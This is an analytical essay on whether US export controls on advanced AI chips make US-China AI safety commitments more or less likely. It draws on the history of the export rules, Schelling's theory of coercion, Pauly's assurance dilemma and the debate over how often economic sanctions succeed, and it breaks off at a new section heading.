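# Whether denying a rival AI chips helps or prevents agreement on AI safety

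## What is being denied, and what a safety agreement would contain

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. A developer short of compute trains fewer and smaller models and can serve fewer users. Compute denial is a policy of keeping a rival from obtaining, renting or making advanced AI chips. The United States has pursued such a policy against China since October 2022 through export controls, which are legal rules that ban the sale, transfer or remote use of a technology abroad or require a licence for it.

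Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have also talked, on and off, about the dangers of AI. Both countries have leading developers, so a promise by one alone would leave much of the danger in place. A safety commitment here means a state's promise about how it builds, tests, uses or reports on AI, made to reduce a danger that both sides share. People who want such commitments disagree about whether the chip restrictions make them more or less likely. Some think the restrictions give China a reason to make a deal, while others think they convince China that talk of safety is a cover for containment.

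### Why a government can withhold chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to withhold than most technologies, which a buyer can usually get from another seller. A few companies control each stage of the chips' production, nearly all of them in the United States or in countries close to it. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the largest share. AMD sells a rival line, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. These companies rely on contract manufacturers, known as foundries, to make their chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market.

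Foundries buy their machines from an equally short list of suppliers. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the think tank CSIS, lists ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. It also lists Lam Research and Applied Materials for other process tools, KLA for inspection equipment and Cymer for light sources, all American. Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that foundries use to print the finest patterns.

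The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim the right to require licenses for goods made abroad, such as chips from a Taiwanese factory, if American technology, software or tools went into making them. Every advanced foundry uses American tools, so the claim covers practically every advanced chip.

CSIS describes the controls as working backwards along this chain. Washington blocked the chips, then the tools and software for making chips, then the components for making the tools. The last two steps are meant to delay self-sufficiency, the denied state's ability to make the withheld technology itself, because a ban on chips alone would work only until Chinese factories caught up.

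### The rules in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules. Its rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell chips to China if they combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. It also restricted the supply of American chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories that produced advanced chips. In response, Nvidia made versions of its chips for the Chinese market with slower connections, which the rule did not cover.

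In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. The new thresholds rest on "total processing performance", or TPP, roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so reducing a chip's connection speed no longer exempted it. Exporters also had to notify the government about certain chips just below the line, while chips for consumer applications got an exemption, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The most far-reaching change was a licence requirement based on where the buyer was headquartered, which also covered sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still stood, according to the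 law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

The first two rules left high-bandwidth memory largely unrestricted, and Chinese firms kept buying it in large volumes, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The rule of 2 December 2024 extended export controls to this memory. It also barred 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three software tools, and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to sell to. *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the official purpose as slowing China's military modernisation and its use of technologies that enable human rights abuses.

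The Biden administration's last rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system in tiers: close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries up to a ceiling, and countries under an American arms embargo hardly at all. It also introduced the first control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, covering certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Most of the requirements were to take effect on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

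Nvidia built the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. The chip had modest processing speed and ample fast memory, which made it more useful for running models than for training them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

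A larger relaxation took effect on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need, and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half its shipments to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' sites outside China. None of these conditions requires a safety commitment from the buyer or the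 Chinese government.

By then the widest remaining gap was rental. A Chinese company that could not buy a leading chip could rent time on one in a data centre abroad. The Singapore-based firm Megaspeed International put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, as TechSpot reported in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against the practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. (American official documents now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI.) The rule has four main parts:

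- Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the Bureau sees a high risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
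- Chip designers from restricted countries have fewer ways to get advanced chips made by foreign foundries.
- The diffusion rule, never enforced, is formally gone.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP at one data centre or across several that work as a unit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Leading developers train on clusters of tens of thousands of chips or more, so a Chinese tenant below the threshold could run models and train small ones, but could not train anything close to a frontier model. Data centres that already rented out more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the terms may still change. Congress may go further. The House has passed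 a bill to write remote access into export control law, and senators want a say over chip licences for China, according to Tang in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Chip export controls have tightened, except for two clear reversals in July 2025 and January 2026. How much compute the controls deny China is disputed.

### What the two governments could promise each other

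"A safety agreement" can mean anything from a telephone hotline to a limit on the size of AI models. These commitments differ in how much a state gives up by making them and in whether they require inspection, which means giving the other side, or a body both sides trust, access to sites, records or machines.

An incident hotline is the least demanding part of a safety agreement. Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government has to give up any capability or reveal anything it wants to keep secret. A hotline also needs no inspection, because a caller finds out at once whether anyone answers.

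A principle of human control would require each side to give up a little more. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Generals mostly want to stay in command anyway, so the promise is easy to keep today, but it would become hard to keep if automated forces came to react much faster than people can. Checking it would take extremely intrusive inspection, because the difference between a weapon that waits for a person and one that does not may be a few lines of software. As a declaration, it depends on trust, and each side has a good deal of room to decide which operations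 count as "major".

Shared testing methods would mean that both countries test new models in the same way for dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons. Sharing these methods gives away some sensitive information, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge, and a list of what one side tests for reveals what worries it. The countries can swap methods without inspections, but if they also promise to run the tests on every powerful model and report the results honestly, each side must either inspect the other or take its word.

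An agreement to keep models from non-state groups, such as terrorists and criminal hackers, would bind companies as well as governments. Developers would have to guard model weights against theft and screen their users. Those that publish their weights for anyone to download, as several leading Chinese developers do, would have to stop doing so for their most dangerous models, giving up part of their business strategy. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model, but only an on-site auditor can judge how well it protects an unpublished one.

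Limits on training require the largest sacrifice. A state might promise not to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute, or to pause training for a time. It would forgo abilities with economic and military value, and it could fall behind for good if the other side cheated. The same limit would keep the leading country from extending its lead (how far its best AI is ahead of the other's, usually counted in months) and the other country from catching up. Neither could responsibly accept such a limit without inspection. Large data centres are hard to hide, but from outside they look much the same whether they are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

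Washington and Beijing have made two of these commitments, the hotline and the human-control principle, and both are among the least demanding. They provide little evidence about whether denying chips helps or hurts the prospects of a limit on training.

### The two positions

Supporters of denial argue that it gives the United States leverage, the ability to win a concession because one can give or withhold something the other side wants. China wants advanced compute and cannot yet make enough of it, and the United States can supply or withhold it. Without the controls, on this view, China could simply buy the chips and would have no reason to make promises in exchange. Denial also lengthens the American lead. China has more reason to accept restraint if it expects to lose an unrestrained race, and the United States has room to slow down for safety if it is well ahead. The argument also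 requires China to believe that the pressure would ease if it complied, a premise that supporters do not always state.

The argument that denial hinders agreement starts with how the Chinese government sees the controls. A government whose rival cuts off its access to chips, then tools, then components, then rented computers will conclude that the rival wants to hold it down, and will see a proposal to limit training as another attempt to do so. Asked about the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry said Washington had "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American wish to discuss AI to fear of losing the race. Denial also gives China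 a strong motive to build its own chip industry, and each step towards self-sufficiency leaves the United States with less to offer.

Evidence that denial helps would include Chinese negotiators offering safety commitments in return for chips, or making more demanding commitments after controls tightened than before. It would also include earlier cases in which a state gave up something important to regain a withheld technology, and signs that China's chip shortage will last for years. Evidence for the opposing view would include talks that China broke off or refused because of the controls, progress that followed a loosening of the controls, and a Chinese chip industry growing faster than it would have without the pressure.

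Official statements are weaker evidence than they look. If the Chinese government wanted the controls lifted, it would say they harm cooperation whether or not they did, and American officials have every reason to credit their own policy with bringing China to the table. Behaviour is more informative, though it can also be ambiguous. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. The offer of chips may already have lost much of its appeal, or Beijing may only be holding out for better ones. Denying China chips may also make no difference to less demanding commitments. Bessent maintained that the agreement on human control had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

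## Taking something away, deterring and compelling: Schelling's distinctions

The argument from leverage treats the chip controls as pressure that China could end by making a promise. But a government may also withhold a technology just because it prefers that a rival not have it, without wanting any promise in return. The licence rules could be identical in both cases. The standard account of the difference comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *Arms and Influence* (1966) dealt mainly with military threats. Much of the later writing on coercion, including economic coercion, starts from his account.

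### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's first chapter, Schelling distinguished two ways to get something from an unwilling opponent. One can take it, which he called brute force, or make the opponent hand it over, which he called coercion. Brute force depends on relative strength, regardless of what the opponent wants. Coercion depends on the opponent's wishes, because the opponent has to expect harm if it refuses and relief if it gives in.

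Brute force can therefore accomplish only what needs no cooperation from the victim. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a fighter can knock a man unconscious, but to get him to jail without carrying him, the fighter needs a hold that hurts when the man resists and stops hurting when he walks.

Keeping chips out of Chinese data centres requires a lot of cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but none from Beijing. A safety commitment does require Beijing's cooperation, because only the Chinese government can make and keep one. A tight enough ban might make some commitments unnecessary by leaving Chinese developers unable to build the models that worry Washington, but it could not by itself produce inspections or shared tests.

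Schelling added that the difference lies in the intent as often as in the instrument. A prison system meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds according to how many it holds, while one meant to deter crime succeeds according to how few it has to hold. The chip controls can be judged in the same two ways. If the aim is to deny China the chips, the controls work for as long as the chips stay out. If the aim is to coerce China, they would succeed if China did what the United States wanted and the controls were then lifted.

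### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling also divided coercion into two kinds in the second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep another party from starting something. Schelling found no good English word for threats or pressure meant to make another party do or stop something, so he proposed "compellence". Compellence is usually harder, for reasons that are all relevant to the chip controls.

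A government can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, which leaves the other side to decide whether anything happens. To compel, it usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side responds, so it needs a form of pressure it can sustain for that long. The United States acted first when it imposed the chip ban in October 2022, so any demand it now attaches to the ban is compellent. Under a deterrent policy, the United States would sell the chips and threaten to stop if China did some specified thing, such as letting a developer publish a dangerous model. The H200 sales that the United States has allowed since January 2026 could in principle support such a threat, but the threat would be weak because Chinese companies have ordered few of those chips.

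Deterrent and compellent threats also differ in timing. A deterrent threat is meant to stand forever. A compellent threat needs a deadline, which Schelling thought was hard to set because the victim can't comply if given too little time and doesn't have to if given too much. The chip controls set no deadline for the Chinese government, and waiting may even suit Beijing if its own chip factories improve in the meantime.

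Schelling also wrote that the demand "do nothing" is simple, while "do something" is ambiguous, and a demand to "cooperate" has no natural end. Demands for results cause more trouble than demands for specific actions. A father who tells his son to get better grades may later disagree with him about whether the grades are good enough, or whether the son tried. "Develop AI responsibly" has the same problem. "Admit inspectors to this data centre on the first of each month" demands a specific action, and both sides would know whether China had done it.

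Lastly, giving in to compellence is more humiliating than being deterred. In the 1950s China shelled Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, but did not invade it, and never had to admit that American threats were part of the reason. The Soviet Union could not do the same in 1962, because it could hardly claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. Schelling saw the same difficulty in the American bombing of North Vietnam. The bombing might make the government there more willing to comply, but it might also make compliance more humiliating, because everyone would see it as submission. The Chinese government has publicly accused Washington of abusing export controls, so it would face the same humiliation if it accepted limits on AI to get the controls lifted.

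Schelling's partial remedy was to make the demand privately, or to leave it somewhat vague, so that the other side could comply without seeming to. Vagueness conflicts with the advice to be clear. A government can avoid this conflict by stating a precise demand only in private, but outsiders then have trouble telling what it asked for. The lack of a public demand attached to the chip controls is therefore evidence, but not proof, that no demand exists.

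Withholding goods can work as compellence, as one of Schelling's examples shows. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France hoped to annex, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French, who depended entirely on those supplies, withdrew. The demand concerned only one valley, and anyone could see whether the troops had gone. Truman also had little reason to keep an ally's army short of supplies once it had left, so a promise to resume deliveries was much easier to believe than a promise to sell China advanced chips would be.

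### A second meaning of "denial"

The word "denial" can cause confusion here because strategists use it for something else. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder contrasted two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker, for instance with a nuclear strike on its cities, whether or not the attack succeeds. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack would fail. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), published in The American Interest, describes the second method as making the target "harder to take, harder to keep, or both".

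Snyder uses "denial" to mean defeating a rival's aim. Compute denial means withholding goods, which defeats an aim only if the rival needs those goods to achieve it and can neither replace them nor manage with fewer. A chip shortage might defeat an attempt to train the world's most capable model but do little to stop an army from putting an existing model into its drones.

Withholding goods can stop a rival from reaching its goal without discouraging it from trying. An army that expects its invasion to fail has good reason not to invade, since failure would leave it worse off. But a country that tries to match Nvidia and falls short still gains factories and engineers.

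### The promise to stop

If a government withholds chips only to weaken a rival, it makes no demand that the rival could meet to end the policy. The rival may still protest, retaliate or build its own chips. To turn the policy into a bargaining move, the government has to say what it wants, make the pressure depend on the rival's response, and offer to stop if the rival complies.

The offer to stop is called assurance, a believable promise that pressure will end if the other party complies. Schelling held that every coercive threat needs this promise, because a threat is meant to give someone a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also understands that standing still is safe. In deterrence, the target can mostly judge the promise from experience, by seeing each day that the guard does not shoot people who stay back. In compellence, the pressure has often already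 begun, and the target has to trust that it will end and that a second demand will not follow. Schelling pointed out that after the missiles left Cuba, the Americans might have had second thoughts and demanded the removal of the anti-aircraft batteries too.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a powerful state can more easily carry out a threat and more easily come back with another demand. They argue that a strong state needs a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of leaving others alone once they have complied.

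They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu or Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatened to put pressure on American forces if it refused. Versions of the story varied in which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and in whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or made further demands.

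Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered their belief in the promise by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by about 0.3 points without reducing belief in the threat, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Power still helped the coercer overall, because it raised belief in the threat more than it lowered belief in the promise.

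The study itself gives a reason to doubt that this last result supports the chip controls. The typical respondent thought it about as likely as not that China would carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more believable. Cebul and colleagues note that where people already believe the threat, more power might add little to it and still damage the promise. The chip ban is already in force, so China has no threat left to doubt. Still, the study surveyed ordinary Americans imagining a military quarrel, so it is only indirect evidence about how Chinese leaders judge American promises about trade.

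In *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly (2025) calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. Actions that make a coercer's threat more believable tend to make its promise to stop less believable. Pauly set out the argument in a 2024 article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, and tests it in the book on efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Pauly distinguishes assurance from both punishment and reward, because its role is to make the threatened punishment conditional on what the target does.

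Suppose that China would lose 100 units of whatever its government cares about under a chip ban, and 30 by making the commitment Washington wants. If China refuses, the ban stays and it loses 100. If it complies, it loses 30, plus the other 100 if the ban stays anyway. If *a* is the probability that the ban stays despite compliance, complying is better only if 30 + 100*a* is less than 100, so *a* must be below 0.7. In general, if the target would lose *c* from the commitment and *p* from the ban, it should comply only when *a* is less than 1 − *c*/*p*.

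A harsher ban can make up for some distrust. If China would lose 200 from the ban instead of 100, it should comply as long as *a* is below 0.85. But suppose the step that doubled the loss also convinced Beijing that Washington wants to hold it down for good, and *a* rose from 0.6 to 0.9. China would have complied with the milder ban, expecting to lose 90 by complying and 100 by refusing. It now refuses the harsher one, because it expects to lose 210 by complying and 200 by refusing. If *a* reaches 1, China will refuse however harsh the ban is.

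There are several reasons why a target might put *a* high. Pauly's main ones fit the chip controls rather well:

- **Several demands may hang on one punishment.** In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its oil money, which moved to an account in Qatar. Before Iran could spend any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. Pauly calls such demands entangled. A chip deal could go the same way after a crisis over Taiwan.
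- **The negotiator may not control the punishment.** Pauly's example is the 2017 law in which Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. Congress is already seeking more control over chip exports to China.
- **A concession may reveal something that invites new demands.** A Chinese government that opened its laboratories to inspectors might worry about what they would find, and what Washington would ask for next.

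A fourth reason, particular to this case, is that the United States values having a rival with weaker AI for its own sake. Scholars long assumed that assurance was automatic, Pauly writes, because punishing is a burden on the coercer, which has no reason to continue once it has got its way. Bombing a country that has surrendered, for example, gains little. The chip ban does cost American companies sales, but the benefit of a weaker rival would not disappear when China signed an agreement. In his first chapter, Schelling made the general point that coercion can work when the victim's pain gives the coercer little satisfaction compared with what the victim can do for it. That condition does not hold for American officials who want China behind in AI whatever it promises.

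Assurance may not always be necessary. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, presents a model in which threats are widely useful because they win a state a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. But the model covers a war that has not begun, when the threatening state can still offer to hold back. The chip ban is already in place, so lifting it is most of what Washington can offer. Pauly also reports a case that is some evidence against his own theory. In 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons although nobody had made much effort to assure it, but some of the work continued in forms that were easier to deny. Great fear can evidently win a partial concession without a promise, though the loss of chips is a much milder threat than invasion.

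### What officials have said the controls are for

Borghard (2021) observed in *Assumption #2*, an essay for the Atlantic Council think tank, that American policymakers tend to avoid describing coercion as such and often present it as deterrence. Official labels therefore do not settle which kind of policy denying China chips is. It is more useful to ask what China would have to do, by the officials' own account, to get the chips.

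President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the aim of the chip ban in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022), he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. No Chinese promise could satisfy that aim, because the reason for the ban would remain even if every Chinese laboratory became very cautious. In Schelling's terms this is brute force, which may be a reasonable policy if agreement is hopeless anyway, or if a long lead is itself the best protection.

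The rules' official purposes, which concern China's military and its human rights abuses, at least refer to things China does, so they could be turned into demands. But the rules do not specify what China would have to change to get the chips back, so for now these purposes also describe an effort to weaken China.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 contains a textbook example of compellence, aimed at data-centre owners. An owner in Malaysia with a large Chinese tenant has 90 days to get a licence and knows what will happen if it doesn't. Washington has published nothing comparable for the Chinese government.

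The H20 is the hardest case to classify. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 research note from Rhodium Group, separates "foundational" controls, meant to hold back China's chip and AI industries, from "transactional" ones, meant for bargaining. It counts the restrictions on chipmaking equipment as foundational. Its example of a transactional control is the restrictions on chip-design software that Washington imposed during the 2025 trade conflict and later withdrew.

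The US government restricted the H20 chip on 9 April 2025, the same day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. In July, when it promised to allow sales again, officials said for the first time that the ban had been a bargaining chip from the start. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US was allowing the sales in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such exchange.

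If Lutnick was right, this was compellence, and it may have worked. But a demand can influence a decision only if the other side hears it first. Officials may have told Beijing in April what would lift the ban, or they may have found a use for the ban only afterwards, and their contradictory statements make the second possibility hard to dismiss. Lutnick also gave a different reason for the sales: he wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. On that view, the chips are worth selling even if China concedes nothing, and the dependence they create might be useful later. None of these accounts includes a safety commitment.

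Washington has used chips as leverage more openly elsewhere. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sam Winter-Levy (2024) sorts American thinking about AI exports into three strategies. Supporters of control want to keep the best technology within a small group of allies. Supporters of diffusion want to sell widely before Chinese competitors arrive. Supporters of leverage want to sell on conditions, and some want those conditions to cover safety. A buyer might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft or set up a national AI safety institute.

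The paper is mainly about countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while seeking American chips through a partnership with Microsoft. So the prospect of chips can apparently win real concessions. But the United States was willing to let the Emirates have plenty of chips, which made its offer believable. One of the concessions was also to reduce ties with China, which is unlikely to have persuaded Beijing that meeting American conditions leads to better treatment.

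### One ban, three demands

Suppose the United States bars China from buying any chip more powerful than the H200, and consider three demands it might announce with the ban.

The first demand is that China stop using AI to modernise its armed forces. No great power would agree to this, and no inspector could confirm it, since armies use much the same models as everyone else. The demand is for a result, with no deadline and no point at which both sides could agree that China had complied. Beijing would sensibly treat the chip ban as permanent and invest in its own chip factories. Despite the stated demand, the policy would work just like one meant only to weaken China.

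The second is that China license rare-earth exports to American manufacturers by 1 March. This is clear, and the manufacturers would know within weeks whether the minerals were arriving. Assurance is also less of a problem, because each side holds something the other needs and can withhold it again if the other cheats. It is by far the best of the three as compellence. But it does nothing for safety, and it uses up some of the leverage, because once Beijing learns that it can get chips by supplying minerals, it has less reason to accept limits on its AI in exchange for them.

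The third is a demand that by 1 June China let a joint team test its most powerful new models, before their developers release them, for the ability to help make biological weapons. In return, the United States would license a fixed number of chips for every three months that the testing continued. The demand requires an action, sets a deadline, and has what Schelling called connectedness, meaning that the pressure and the demand concern the same subject. This helps to show where the demand ends. The instalments also help, because neither side has to trust the other for more than three months at a time.

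The offer is still difficult to accept. The tests would show Washington how capable Chinese models are, and China would be publicly letting in foreign testers under pressure. This would be less humiliating if American models went through the same tests and the two governments announced the scheme jointly. Every instalment would also give away some of America's lead, and a future president or Congress might stop the deliveries.

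Suppose that Washington announces all three demands at once. China could accept the testing in full and still get no chips because it had not reformed its army, so the prospect of chips would no longer give it a reason to accept the testing. Pauly found this pattern in South Africa, where leaders under sanctions over both apartheid and nuclear weapons saw that giving way on the weapons alone would bring no relief. The actual chip controls resemble this case, since officials have justified them at various times by the American lead, the Chinese military, human rights and the supply of magnets. A Chinese official who wanted to offer safety measures in exchange for chips could not tell from these statements which controls Washington would lift in return.

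Pauly's remedy is to tie each demand to its own punishment. The United States could keep its restrictions on chipmaking equipment for military reasons, say openly that they are not negotiable, and set aside one class of chips to offer China solely in exchange for testing. Rhodium's division of controls into foundational and transactional would work for this if Washington announced which were which before the talks began.

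## What the sanctions datasets show, and what they cannot

Schelling and Pauly describe what economic pressure needs to win a concession, but neither gives a success rate. The usual source for such a rate is a collection of cases that Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, two former US Treasury officials, began in 1982. Their best-known finding is that sanctions succeed about a third of the time. Whether that figure is useful for judging the chip controls depends on what they counted as a sanction and as a success.

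### How Hufbauer and Schott keep score

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) defines sanctions as a government's deliberate withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations. The sender is the country that imposes sanctions, and the target is the country it imposes them on. The third edition covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador during a coup in 2000. Some cases involve several targets, goals or phases, so there are 204 observations in total. The United States was a sender in 109 of the cases. The book leaves out ordinary trade negotiations, and it probably misses many sanctions between smaller countries and many threats made in private.

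Each observation gets two scores from 1 to 4. The first measures the policy result: 1 for failure, 2 for an unclear but possibly positive outcome, 3 if the sender partly achieved its goal, and 4 if it largely or entirely did. The second measures the contribution of the sanctions: 1 if they made things worse, 2 if they did little or nothing, 3 if they helped substantially, and 4 if they were decisive. An observation counts as a success if the product of the two scores is 9 or more. Both scores must therefore be at least 3, since 4 × 2 is 8.

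In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, which can yield plutonium for bombs. The United States and Canada put financial pressure on Seoul, and it cancelled the purchase. The senders got all they had asked for, so the policy result is 4. Hufbauer and colleagues also judge the pressure decisive, so its contribution is 4 and the total is 16, the highest possible. But the contribution score depends on what they think South Korea would have done without the pressure. If a historian found that Seoul was already losing interest in the plant and lowered the contribution to 2, the total would be 8, and the case would count as a failure.

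Many cases are this close to the cutoff. Of the 70 successes, 22 score exactly 9, and another 20 observations score 8. If the cutoff were 12, the success rate would drop from 34% to about 24%. The book also calls a contribution of 3 "substantial" in one chapter and "modest" in another. One of the dataset's compilers explained in Cato Unbound that the cutoff is "not total victory", which is rare in diplomacy.

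The authors sort the observations by what the sender wanted. The success rates for the various goals changed a good deal between the second edition and the third, although the overall rate did not:

| Sender's goal | 1990 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 17 of 51 (33%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |
| Change of regime | 11 of 21 (52%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| End to a minor military adventure | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
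| Weaker military potential | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Other major change of policy | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| All | 41 of 120 (34%) | 70 of 204 (34%) |

Part of the change comes from adding new cases from the 1990s, and some of the rest comes from reclassifying old ones. In 1990 the authors classified a demand to give up nuclear reprocessing as a modest change of policy. By 2007 they had moved such cases, including South Korea's, to the category for military potential. So the rate for a given type of goal depends partly on how the authors classified cases that fit either of two categories.

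### Pape's recount

The political scientist Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went through the 40 cases that the 1990 edition had counted as successes, out of 115, and accepted five. Pape credits sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came first, and there is no more credible explanation for the concession. His reasons for striking the other 35 were these:

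- Force decided 18 cases. Biafra, for example, fell to 200,000 Nigerian troops after two and a half years of war. Britain and France left Suez in 1956 under American financial pressure, but the Soviet Union had also threatened them with nuclear attack.
- The target made no meaningful concession in eight. India had already chosen the farm policy that the United States demanded of it in 1965.
- Six were commercial disputes, mostly about compensation for property that a government had seized.
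- Three were impossible to decide. In two of these, either military or economic pressure would probably have been enough, and in the third there was too little evidence that the targets had changed anything.

Pape considers three of the five remaining successes trivial: the Soviet Union released British prisoners in 1933, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem in 1979, and El Salvador kept three killers of American citizens in prison in 1987. The other two are South Korea's reprocessing plant and Nepal's agreement to stop buying weapons from China after India partly closed the border in 1989. Pape also removed wartime blockades, trade disputes, embargoes on strategic goods and double entries from the full list, which left 85 valid cases. The success rate is therefore 6%, or 9% if the three undecidable cases count as successes too.

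Pape found little sign that harsher sanctions work better. The target lost at least 4.6% of its gross national product (GNP) in only eight of the 85 cases. One of these was a success (Nepal) and one could not be judged either way (Lesotho), and those two countries lost the least of the eight. Pape argues that this is because nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as their country's interests, modern governments are good at finding substitutes, and rulers can shift the losses onto groups without power. The first two reasons apply to China, which has a capable state and a large programme to make its own chips.

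Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998), and Pape answered with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides asking different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve major political goals by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped alongside the sender's other actions. They maintain that sanctions are often a necessary part of a campaign that relies mainly on force.

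The 2007 edition still counts 32 of the 35 successes that Pape rejected. The other three, India's annexation of Hyderabad, an American dispute with Brazil and a French one with Tunisia, now score below 9 and no longer count as successes. The League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925 keeps the maximum score of 16, which is hard to defend if Pape is right that the League had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a show of naval force.

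Pape's question, whether sanctions work without military backing, is closer to the one about chips, because nobody is threatening force to get a safety commitment. The distinction matters less for modest demands than for others. Hufbauer and colleagues count covert or military measures in only 7 of the 43 observations of modest demands, so force explains little of the 51% success rate for these demands.

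### Success compared with what?

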